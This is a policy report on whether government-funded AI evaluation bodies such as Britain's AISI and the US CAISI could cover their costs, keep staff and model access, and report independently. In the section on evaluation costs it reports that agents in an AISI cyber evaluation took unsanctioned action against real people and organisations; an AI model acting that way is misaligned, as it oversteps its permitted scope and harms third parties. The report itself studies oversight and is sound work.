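# Can publicly funded AI evaluation and audit capacity become self-sustaining?

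## What evaluation capacity is and what self-sustaining means

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. A hospital may want to know how often one of these models gives false medical information, and a government may want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Answering such questions takes specialists, equipment and a good deal of cooperation from the developer. Several governments now run institutes that do this work, mostly with money that a legislature or finance ministry grants for a fixed period and then has to renew. Whether the work could continue without that money depends on what it requires and what counts as continuing.

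### Evaluation, audit and verification

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. In a human uplift study, for instance, researchers ask people with little biology training to plan a laboratory procedure, some with a model's help and some without, and compare the results.

An audit is an independent examination of a company's safety and security claims and practices, as well as its models, against a standard, using non-public information. METR, a non-profit evaluator, did something close to this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's method, evaluation results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four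 proposed assurance levels, but they say that full auditing as they envision it does not exist yet.

Verification is narrower. It means confirming that a specific claim by a company or state is true, or that a specific commitment has been kept. One example is checking a developer's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Outsiders have done little verification so far, partly because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, companies rarely make claims specific enough to verify.

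Assurance is the umbrella term for evaluation, audit, verification and certification sold or supplied to build justified trust. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's brief for the Partnership on AI, defines it as assessing and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. Communication matters because findings that aren't shared can't build trust.

### What the capacity consists of

Evaluation capacity depends first on skilled staff, who are scarce. The US telecommunications agency NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability. *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), part of its resulting report, records the complaint that too few people could do the work. Anthropic commented that the talent for red-teaming, the adversarial probing of a system for weaknesses, was inside private AI labs. Evaluators therefore recruit from the same pool of people as the companies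 they test.

Those staff need test suites, which take surprisingly long to build. Dias describes how Indian evaluators adapted an existing test of social bias. Before running any experiments, they had to check and rewrite the question templates, have annotators review them, translate them by machine into seven languages, have translators check the results, and devise new metrics. Suites also become less useful if a developer trains a model on the test questions, because a good score then no longer means much. Companies often decline to promise not to do this.

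Evaluation also takes computing power. Stanford's HELM, a broad benchmark from an earlier generation of models, tested 30 models on 42 scenarios. According to Dias, this required about $38,000 in fees for access to closed models and some 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. Some evaluations need secure facilities as well. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a 2025 memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of testing whether a model supplies detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons. Building such a test may draw on classified material, so Thurnherr and colleagues would keep that work inside government.

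The last ingredient is access to the model, which comes in degrees. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the model's workings, such as the reasoning steps it writes out before it answers. White-box access includes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Separately, an evaluator may get training data, documentation, or a version of the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators work with black-box access, and that pre-release access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

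An evaluator with a large enough budget can hire people, build tests, rent processors and fit out a secure room. It cannot buy access on the open market, because only the company under examination can grant it, and that company is usually free to refuse.

### Who supplies it

State AI institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest for which Brundage and colleagues give figures, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, had substantially less as of January 2026. Brundage and colleagues also give staff figures for two non-profits, roughly 21 to 50 for METR and 15 to 20 for Apollo Research, which concentrates on deceptive behaviour in models. Commercial firms such as Irregular, Gray Swan and Haize Labs sell security testing and attempts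 to break a model's safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the non-profits and state institutes together have "a few hundred full-time employees" working specifically on frontier AI. They call their figures approximate and give no headcount for the commercial firms, so the true total is somewhat higher. By these figures, METR and Apollo together had at most 70 people, fewer than the British institute's technical staff alone, so one government employs a large part of the world's independent capacity.

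In ordinary computer security, penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system, and certification against general security standards are mature trades, and some leading AI developers already pay for such services. Private firms will evidently supply assurance where there is a settled standard and a willing buyer, but both are still in short supply for the risks peculiar to frontier models.

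### Why the state stepped in

The case against leaving evaluation to AI developers and their customers usually starts with the customers, who cannot judge the product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes organisations that rely on static benchmarks, in-house demonstrations and short trials, which reveal little about how a system performs in real use. When buyers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, a careless developer can make the same claims while spending less on precautions. Officials are not much better informed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that competition keeps much knowledge of frontier capabilities secret and that the briefings policymakers do get tend to be "high-level and sanitized", and it wants a government team to produce "answers the market won't".

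Buyers' ignorance is a weaker argument for public funding than it seems, because people who cannot judge a product can insist that the seller have it certified. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, grew because of this kind of demand. If missing information were the only problem, a government could require disclosure, perhaps accredit some testers, and let the industry pay.

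The harder problem is that the buyer is often not the person harmed. A law firm that licenses a model to summarise contracts loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen, so it has no commercial reason to pay for a test of the model's biological risks. The developer has too little reason to pay because it would bear only a fraction of the damage. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that publicly accountable bodies should do more of the evaluation work where the incentives of companies and third-party evaluators are not aligned with preventing a harm.

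Test results also benefit people who did not pay for them. Once an evaluator publishes a finding, anyone can use it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Economists call such things public goods. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, lists policymakers, regulators, other companies and individual consumers among those who can use well-reported results to compare systems and assess risks. Suppose a test costs £2 million and is worth £100,000 to each of 100 organisations. Its total value is £10 million, yet no organisation would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. Keeping the results secret and selling them would bring in some revenue but lose most of the benefit.

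*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls for governments to fund frontier evaluation as a public good, on a par with the US standards institute NIST, the drug regulator's testing apparatus and the framework of financial audit, and to insulate it by law from the companies whose systems it measures. The comparison with financial audit somewhat weakens the case for government funding, since companies pay for their own audits. The fact that many people benefit from a check means that someone must organise the payment, but it doesn't settle whether the money should come from general taxation, the industry or some other group of users.

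Governments also have a further motive: they want people to use AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents assurance as a way to build the confidence that adoption requires. Private payment seems most plausible for this part of the work because buyers and sellers both stand to gain.

### Three tests

In this report, a body is "self-sustaining" if it can cover its full cost, keep its staff and access, and report freely, all without a yearly discretionary grant from government. A body can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

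The money test divides a body's income from outside the yearly grant by its full cost, and the body passes if the ratio is 1 or above. Full cost has to include whatever the body currently gets free or puts off, such as donated computing credits, staff on loan from a ministry and the replacement of worn-out test suites. Otherwise the ratio will be too high. Charitable donations count as outside income, so a non-profit that takes no government money can pass, though the test doesn't measure whether its donors will keep giving.

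The operation test is whether staff and access persist. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation bodies, found that project funding can produce good individual evaluations but does not by itself sustain a standing capacity, which it defines as dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's AI safety institute had the team and the mandate but, as far as the public record shows, no dedicated computing power. A body funded project by project may balance its books every year and still be unable to keep evaluating a model as it is updated, because the people who tested the last version have left.

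An evaluator passes the independence test if no payer can change its findings, whether by delaying them, suppressing them, or narrowing the question until the answer is harmless. The test also applies when the payer is a government, so an evaluator fails if a minister can hold back an awkward report. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators founded in December 2025, has proposed minimum conditions. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal.

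A body can pass some of the tests and fail others. The Northfield Laboratory, an invented example, costs £20 million a year to run and earns £22 million in fees from two frontier developers, so its money ratio is 1.1 and it passes on money. It also passes on operation, because its staff have permanent contracts and both developers have agreed to three years of access. But it fails on independence, because its contract with each developer lets that developer veto publication.

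Now suppose the government replaces the fees with a yearly grant of £22 million and passes a law that forbids ministers to interfere with the reports. Northfield becomes independent, but its money ratio drops to zero, and whether its team is still there in two years depends on the next budget. Or suppose a foundation gives the £22 million and asks for no say in the results, but the developers, annoyed by a critical report, decline to renew access. Northfield is then fully funded and has complete editorial freedom, but it has no unreleased models to test.

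### Four possible end states

In a commercial market, evaluators are funded by fees from developers, business customers or insurers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses the TÜV, German inspection bodies that date back to the era of steam boilers, as a model and urges the creation of similar institutions before a first disaster compels it. Because fees fund the evaluators, a market can meet the financial test for being self-sustaining. Its main weakness is independence, since an evaluator's income may come from the company it evaluates.

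A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, set by law, that funds the industry's oversight whatever the findings. Brundage and colleagues list it among the alternatives to payment by the audited company and think that even a small levy could, in some cases, support a substantial expansion. An evaluator funded this way would no longer depend on the annual budget, but a later legislature could still amend, cap or repeal the law that created the levy. Facing that political risk less often than every year is a real gain, but it does not make the evaluator self-sustaining.

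The state funds a permanent public service indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. Such a laboratory would fail the money test by design. It could still pass the other two, and someone who cares mainly about whether the testing gets done may not mind the failure.

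The remaining possibility is a mixture of public and private evaluation. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) drew on nine evaluation regimes in other industries. According to Thurnherr and colleagues' summary, it found that public bodies tend to take a larger part where risks are high and information is sensitive, though too much public involvement may make a regime less efficient. Brundage and colleagues favour audits carried out mostly by private organisations under public oversight, because they think governments struggle to hire and adapt fast enough, but several of them work for organisations that would supply those audits. In a mixture, the question of self-sufficiency has no single answer, because security testing for corporate customers might cover its costs while bioweapons testing never does.

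### The hope under examination

Thurnherr, Trager and their co-authors take the optimistic view that public bodies can help create a flourishing ecosystem and, ideally, "a self-sustaining market for evaluations in the future". Their memo is more about building tests than running them, though they note that the two are hard to separate. They discuss twelve measures, including free software tools, research grants, accreditation of evaluators, and having state institutes negotiate access on behalf of third parties.

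Part of their reasoning is that evaluation capacity needs protection from budget cuts. Public spending is under pressure in some countries, and if a state institute is the only competent evaluator, a cut removes the whole capacity at once. They call this a "single point of failure". But they also see a danger that evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies will lean towards favourable results.

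They see this support as temporary. They write that paying for third parties' projects or taking on their legal liability might be neither sustainable nor desirable in the long run, but would help "in the next 2-4 years". After that, governments could concentrate on overseeing the main actors and rewarding good work. The memo is dated January 2025, so that period ends between early 2027 and early 2029.

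## What governments pay for now and how the money can stop

AISI and its American counterpart both depend on government appropriations, so someone has to request their funding again whenever a grant runs out. Both kept their grants in 2026, but the American centre stopped publishing its findings and AISI temporarily lost access to new American models. Funding is only one of the things that can fail, though it is the easiest to track.

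### Britain: a four-year plan and a yearly vote

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so it has no separate legal existence. Its funding starts with a spending review, in which each department negotiates several years' budgets with the Treasury at once. In the 2025 review, the UK government set day-to-day budgets to 2028-29 and capital budgets to 2029-30. DSIT's settlement included £240 million for AISI.

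The department then divides its settlement among programmes. Its research spending plans, published in October 2025, allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). Parliament votes the money one year at a time, through documents called Estimates, and a Supplementary Estimate adjusts the figures before the year ends. DSIT's memorandum for the 2025-26 adjustment lists an extra £40.5 million for a programme called AI Exemplars and a shift of £14.5 million between years in a life-sciences manufacturing fund. AISI's allocation could likewise rise or fall without a new spending review.

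DSIT calls its figures a guide and says it may "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". The £240 million is therefore a plan that the department can revise, and a minister could shrink AISI without repealing a law.

The plan also gradually reduces what AISI's budget can buy. DSIT describes the £60 million a year as enough to "maintain current operations", but it is 9% less than the 2025/26 figure and does not rise with inflation. If inflation is 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16% less than AISI had that year. AISI and the British contribution to EU programmes are the only two of the nine lines in DSIT's plan that end the period lower than they began. Funding for the National Measurement System, which pays for the country's measurement laboratories, rises from £130 million to £145 million.

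Recent practice in DSIT gives little reason to think that AISI would be safer as an agency at arm's length from the department. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025-26, Building Digital UK, which extends fast broadband, went from executive agency to directorate in November, and the UK Space Agency would join the department from April 2026. If DSIT can absorb agencies that easily, protecting AISI effectively would probably take a statute.

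### The extra £120 million

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI, equal to two years of its planned budget. John Healey, the Chancellor, confirmed the investment in his Budget four days later, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, although in the same announcement it gave the AI Economics Institute £23 million "over the next three years" and promised £10 million a year for work on jobs. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association techUK, also repeat the £120 million without giving a period.

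How long the new money lasts matters a lot to AISI, which mostly needs people. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year until 2030. Spread over two years, it would raise the budget to £120 million a year, after which the budget would halve. A director who expected that drop would be wise to buy processors and commission outside research, and would hesitate to hire specialists on permanent contracts.

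HM Treasury says the money will pay for testing new AI systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards. The existing plan only maintains current operations, so the new sum has to pay for any growth in this work. AISI will also have more competition for staff inside government, because the same Budget funds two bodies that will want to hire many of the same people. It set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) go rogue, and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical computer systems.

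Ministers gave less support to the private market that might one day take over some of AISI's work. techUK, a named delivery partner for the government's roadmap on third-party assurance, points out that the roadmap has no dedicated funding line, although a public procurement scheme now covers AI assurance. The new money therefore mainly expands the capacity that depends most on appropriations.

### The United States: one year at a time

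The American centre began in 2023 under an executive order by President Biden and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists what he wanted from it, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The next administration could easily remake the centre, as it did twice, because the centre owes its existence to an executive order.

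CAISI, which is part of NIST, gets its money through Congress. The president requests a budget, House and Senate committees each write a bill, the two chambers agree on a text, and the president signs it. The law covers one fiscal year, starting on 1 October. For fiscal 2026 the administration wanted to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. Congress refused, and the Senate Appropriations Committee put the agreed total for NIST at $1.847 billion. According to Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, the statement accompanying the agreement directed "no less than $55,000,000" to AI. CAISI's share was $10 million, or about half a percent of NIST's budget.

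An explanatory statement sets out how Congress expects an agency to divide its money. Unless the law itself adopts the figure, the statement does not strictly bind the agency, though few agencies want to defy the committees that fund them. Late funding is a bigger problem. The fiscal 2026 agreement came out on 5 January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year. When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the old rate of spending and rules out new projects. If it doesn't, agencies have to stop much of their work. Either outcome does more harm to an institute that has to test a model in the few weeks before launch than to a laboratory with a ten-year programme.

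In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations asked the House Appropriations Committee to raise NIST's funding for fiscal 2027 (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the software company Workday and a software industry association, so some of the demand for public evaluation comes from industry. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported its bill on 15 May. According to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the bill gives NIST as a whole $4 million less than the president requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields in which NIST and two other science agencies should do research. The Senate bill totals about $81 billion, more than 8,000 times CAISI's allocation. An allocation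 that small rarely decides anyone's vote, so legislators can keep it or cut it in a budget fight with almost no one noticing.

Proposals in Congress would also authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times what it gets now. An authorisation only permits spending up to a limit. The appropriations committees still have to provide the money each year, and they often provide only part of it. An authorisation would, however, give the centre a basis in statute, so a president could not rename or dissolve it by order. On 8 November 2026, five weeks into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget.

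### A centre that kept its budget and stopped publishing

CAISI lost two directors in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with its $10 million in funding. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration gave no reason for Fall's departure and that the head of NIST took over on an interim basis.

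Meanwhile, other officials were taking over the subject. In May the White House had CAISI remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order. A national-security memorandum from the same period discussed AI threats but left CAISI out. Gold Eagle, a scheme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, also left it out. The centre continued to evaluate models internally.

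Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of a model's hacking ability may help attackers, and security agencies can reasonably ask to see it first. But the order covered all of CAISI's model assessments, and NDTV notes that the centre had previously published on Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with the skill could have repeated that work, so withholding assessments like these protects less. The halt was also meant to last while officials implemented the order, but AP found that the centre was still not publishing five months later. Members of Congress had started asking about the halt in August.

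AP also reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays an October report in The Information, is consistent with AP's report. It cites a White House official who described a plan to move three of the centre's senior people to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. It also says Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

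Critics told AP that findings might now be softened to please the industry. Others thought that a centre closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. They may be right, but an evaluator's budget can then grow while its freedom to report shrinks. OpenAI, which the centre tests, has defended it against the government that funds it, asking policymakers for more money and support for the centre. State funding therefore does not settle whether an evaluator is independent.

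### Seventeen days without new American models

AISI's trouble came from the same officials. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that in late September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The story came from Politico, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The US government said it wanted to secure its own systems before the models went to partners.

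Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's testing is voluntary, and it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

The White House then reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the news from The Telegraph on 11 October, 17 days after the first reports of the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day, Narayan said that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

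The interruption in AISI's access lasted longer than the seventeen days between two news reports, but it did not affect every leading model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee earlier in September, before the press noticed the gap, that the institute lacked Anthropic's latest model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to other leading models.

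Even a short gap can matter, because pre-release testing has a deadline. Suppose a developer gives evaluators three weeks before launch and a government blocks access for 17 days. The evaluators have four days left, and if the developer launches on schedule, most of their findings will come after the release.

Business Standard calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and it is hard to see how a larger budget would have prevented any of this. Money does help indirectly, by paying for the expertise that makes developers want AISI's tests. De Zoete attributes his institute's access to "trusted relationships", but a third party outside those relationships made the decision in September.

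The White House singled out AISI as the agency of a foreign government, a problem an American non-profit would not have had. But being part of a government also gave AISI a minister who could raise the matter in Washington, which a non-profit would have lacked.

### Would a legal right to test solve it?

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them, including to source code, and fine developers that refuse. The Office is part of the Commission, so its money comes from the EU's annual budgets, within a seven-year financial framework that ends in 2027. It depends on appropriations as much as AISI does, but it does not have to rely on developers' goodwill for access to models on the European market.

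One remaining limit is that the Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on the EU market. The right to inspect an unreleased model is much less clear, although findings can most easily change what happens in the weeks before release. Another limit is that the leading developers are mostly American. Earlier in 2026 the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If it did so again, a European demand for access would force the company to disobey either the US government or the EU, and the US government has more power over it. A law could still have helped Britain in September, because the White House made a request rather than an order, and a legal duty to AISI would have given a company good reason to decline.

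Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million a year. A smaller country's institute with that budget can do useful research and take part in joint tests, but a developer loses little by ignoring it. Its best route to unreleased models is probably through a larger partner, so it is also vulnerable to the partner losing access.

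### The two institutes on the three tests

On the public record, neither AISI nor CAISI has fee income close to its costs, so neither is self-sustaining. AISI's larger grant does not change that. It is more useful to compare how far ahead they can plan. AISI has funding figures up to 2030, though DSIT may revise them, while CAISI has to wait for Congress to decide its funding each year.

AISI and the American centre have opposite operational weaknesses. AISI has a growing budget and a large technical staff, but it lost access to a model it wanted to test. Access was less of a concern for the American centre, because it works for the government that was insisting on seeing models first, but it lost two directors between April and July and has had other departures since. In principle each has what the other lacks, but the September request made it harder for them to combine their strengths.

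CAISI and AISI differ more clearly in their independence. CAISI failed that test in June, when officials stopped it from publishing, and the later reporting arrangements make it less likely to pass. Nothing comparable has come to light about AISI. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee about the missing Anthropic model before the White House's request became public, which is mildly encouraging. But ministers control AISI's budget and staff, and they want good relations with Washington and the developers, two of which have promised model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory. AISI's independence has not yet really been tested, so nobody knows what would happen if it wanted to publish something that badly embarrassed Washington or a developer.

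### A laboratory outside the civil service

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a National AI Laboratory offers a partial remedy. The laboratory would be a federally funded research and development centre, a type of organisation the United States has used since the 1940s. The government pays for such a centre and sets its broad purpose, and a university, non-profit or company runs it under contract. The California Institute of Technology, for example, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Federal procurement rules let an agency sign such an agreement for up to five years at a time and renew it after a review.

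The main advantage is in staffing. The contractor employs the scientists, so it can hire faster and pay more than civil service scales allow. It also chooses the director, although the sponsoring agency often has a say in senior appointments. A White House that disliked a director's previous employer could still push for a replacement, but it would have to pressure the contractor, which is slower and more visible than asking an official to resign. If they avoid conflicts of interest, these centres may also handle secret government material and companies' confidential data, both of which are needed to test for bioweapons risk.

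The laboratory would be less independent than its distance from the government suggests. Its contract would set out who may publish what, and a sponsor can reserve the right to review reports before they come out. If CAISI had been this kind of laboratory in June 2026, the same officials could have used such a clause to stop its publications. Congress could prevent this by writing a right to publish into the law that sets up the laboratory, with a narrow exception for material that would help an attacker and a deadline for any security review.

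A five-year contract would commit the agency to working with the laboratory, but the payments would still come out of yearly appropriations, which Congress can reduce at any point. Better pay also means that a small appropriation employs fewer specialists. If a specialist in the civil service costs $500,000 a year with computing and overheads, $10 million pays for 20 of them. If the laboratory has to spend $800,000 on each to compete with the developers, it pays for 12.

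## What evaluation costs and when fees could cover it

An evaluator that gave up its grant would have to earn the same money from customers. How hard that would be depends on how much of its spending is for individual tests and how much is for fixed costs, which it incurs every year even if nobody orders a test. Its customers would have to share those fixed costs.

### The parts of the cost

Staff are mostly a fixed cost, because an evaluator that dismissed its biosecurity team after one model release would struggle to reassemble it before the next. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has recruited top technical people at lower salaries than the private sector offers. Some of them presumably accept less because they want to do public service, and a commercial firm would have to pay them more. If it paid 100 specialists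 £100,000 a year above AISI's rates, the same work would cost £10 million more a year.

The cost of running models is the best documented part of evaluation costs, and it depends on how many tests customers order. A narrow test can be very cheap. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), agents attempt 40 construction-finance tasks five times each, which at list prices would cost about $12 with Anthropic's small Haiku model and $57 with its larger Opus 4.8. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent through eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking that records costs. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over one software-engineering benchmark can cost more than $2,200. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a cost of about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which an agent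 tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers.

Those are prices for one run, and one run is weak evidence. On a customer-service benchmark that Hugging Face cites, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight. HAL spent about $40,000 to put nine models through nine benchmarks once. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, or some $36,000 per model. Cost already limits what academic groups can test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing test because the run would have cost about $20,000. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. That is a lot for a university, but an institute of AISI's size could pay it.

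The cost of an evaluation depends heavily on which model is tested. *Frontier3DBench* (2026) gave coding agents 145 3D design tasks. The average task cost about $1.01 with OpenAI's Sol and $21.17 with Anthropic's Opus, although Sol scored higher. A safety evaluator has to test whichever model the developer is about to release, so it can't save money by choosing a cheaper one, as a business looking for a design tool could.

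Some low figures also depend on the developers' pricing. *FutureSim* (2026) tested two frontier models through subscription plans at roughly $220 a month each, and estimated that the same experiments might have cost ten times more at metered prices. An evaluator that relies on such plans would pay much more if the developer changed the terms.

Evaluators need outside experts for two jobs. The first is taking a new test, to provide a human score to compare with the model's. AISI had holders of doctorates or equivalent professionals answer its chemistry and biology questions, and they scored 48% on chemistry and 38% on biology. For METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems with an eight-hour limit, human experts made 71 attempts. At £100 an hour, 71 full-length attempts would cost about £57,000. An evaluator pays for this once per test suite. The second job is taking part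 in a human uplift trial, which tests one particular model, so a much stronger model calls for a new trial. If 100 participants each spent 40 hours in a laboratory at £25 an hour, their pay alone would cost £100,000 per trial.

Evaluators also need somewhere safe to run models that can attack other computers. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described changes to its security and said that some work remained. Two weeks later NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for anyone who trains or evaluates AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills, outside auditors, infrastructure used only once, and network access through a monitored gateway among them. The gateway and drills add to fixed costs, while single-use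 infrastructure adds to the cost of every engagement.

### The break-even point

Call the yearly fixed cost F. An engagement, meaning one paid job for one customer, sells at a price p and has a direct cost v, which covers things like model use and participants' pay. Each engagement then contributes p − v towards the fixed cost, and the number of engagements an evaluator has to sell each year to break even is

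N = F / (p − v)

A hypothetical firm with eight staff checks customer-service chatbots. Its staff and office cost £1.5 million a year. It charges £35,000 per check and spends another £10,000 on each, leaving a margin of £25,000, so it breaks even at 60 checks a year. Thousands of companies use such chatbots. If even a small share of them want a check, fees can cover the firm's costs, and losing one customer would do it little harm.

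A frontier evaluator might also need 60 engagements, but it would have to find them among perhaps ten developers. Its fixed costs are far higher because it has to maintain expertise in biology, cyber attacks and deceptive behaviour, and keep replacing tests that go out of date.

### How quickly tests wear out

A test suite wears out when the best models pass nearly everything in it, because it can then no longer show how far their abilities extend. Suppose a suite costs B to build and lasts L years, and everything else that the evaluator has to pay for regardless of orders costs R a year. Then

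F = R + B / L

Suppose, for illustration, that R is £56 million, B is £12 million and L is three years. The suite then costs £4 million a year and F is £60 million, which matches the annual amount DSIT plans for AISI. At a margin of £1 million per engagement, the evaluator has to sell 60 engagements a year, or six to each of ten developers. If the suite lasts only one year, F rises to £68 million and the evaluator has to sell 68.

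| Life of the test suite | Yearly fixed cost | Engagements needed at a £1m margin | Engagements needed at a £0.5m margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | £60m | 60 | 120 |
| 1 year | £68m | 68 | 136 |
| 4 months | £92m | 92 | 184 |

METR's task suite had a life of roughly four months. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its revised measurement, *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of a little over five hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks, so the suite had reached its ceiling for the best model in just over three months.

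Other tests have lost their usefulness more slowly. AISI reports that models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time two years later, which still leaves room to measure improvement. Models have far surpassed the human score on its biology questions, so those questions are now of little use for judging which of two strong models is more dangerous. AISI also cites the security firm Irregular, which saw the success rate on its hardest tasks rise from near zero to roughly 60%.

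Making tests of long tasks harder extends their useful life less than one might hope, because the horizon grows exponentially. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, describes METR's horizons as doubling every few months. If the doubling time is four months and today's horizon is 16 hours, a suite that lasts one year has to cover three doublings, so its longest tasks should take a person 128 hours, or about three working weeks. A suite that lasts three years has to cover nine doublings, which means tasks of 8,192 hours, or about four working years. Nobody could afford to pay experts to set the human score on tasks that long. Even the one-year suite is expensive: paying three experts £100 an hour to complete each of ten 128-hour tasks would cost £384,000. Longer-lasting suites therefore raise B as well as L. If the trend continues, evaluators will probably have to accept suites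 that don't last long, or find ways to assess long tasks without having people complete them.

AISI found that two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An evaluation suite that has become too easy for the best closed models can therefore still measure the best open ones for a while. It is less clear who would buy those measurements, since any competitor could run the same tests.

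### Could ten developers buy sixty engagements?

The developers could probably afford the fees. An engagement with a direct cost of £200,000 would be priced at £1.2 million, so six a year would cost each developer £7.2 million. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, so the fee would be noticeable but bearable for a large company. A small developer would find it much harder to pay, and it is generous to assume that all ten developers would pay an equal share.

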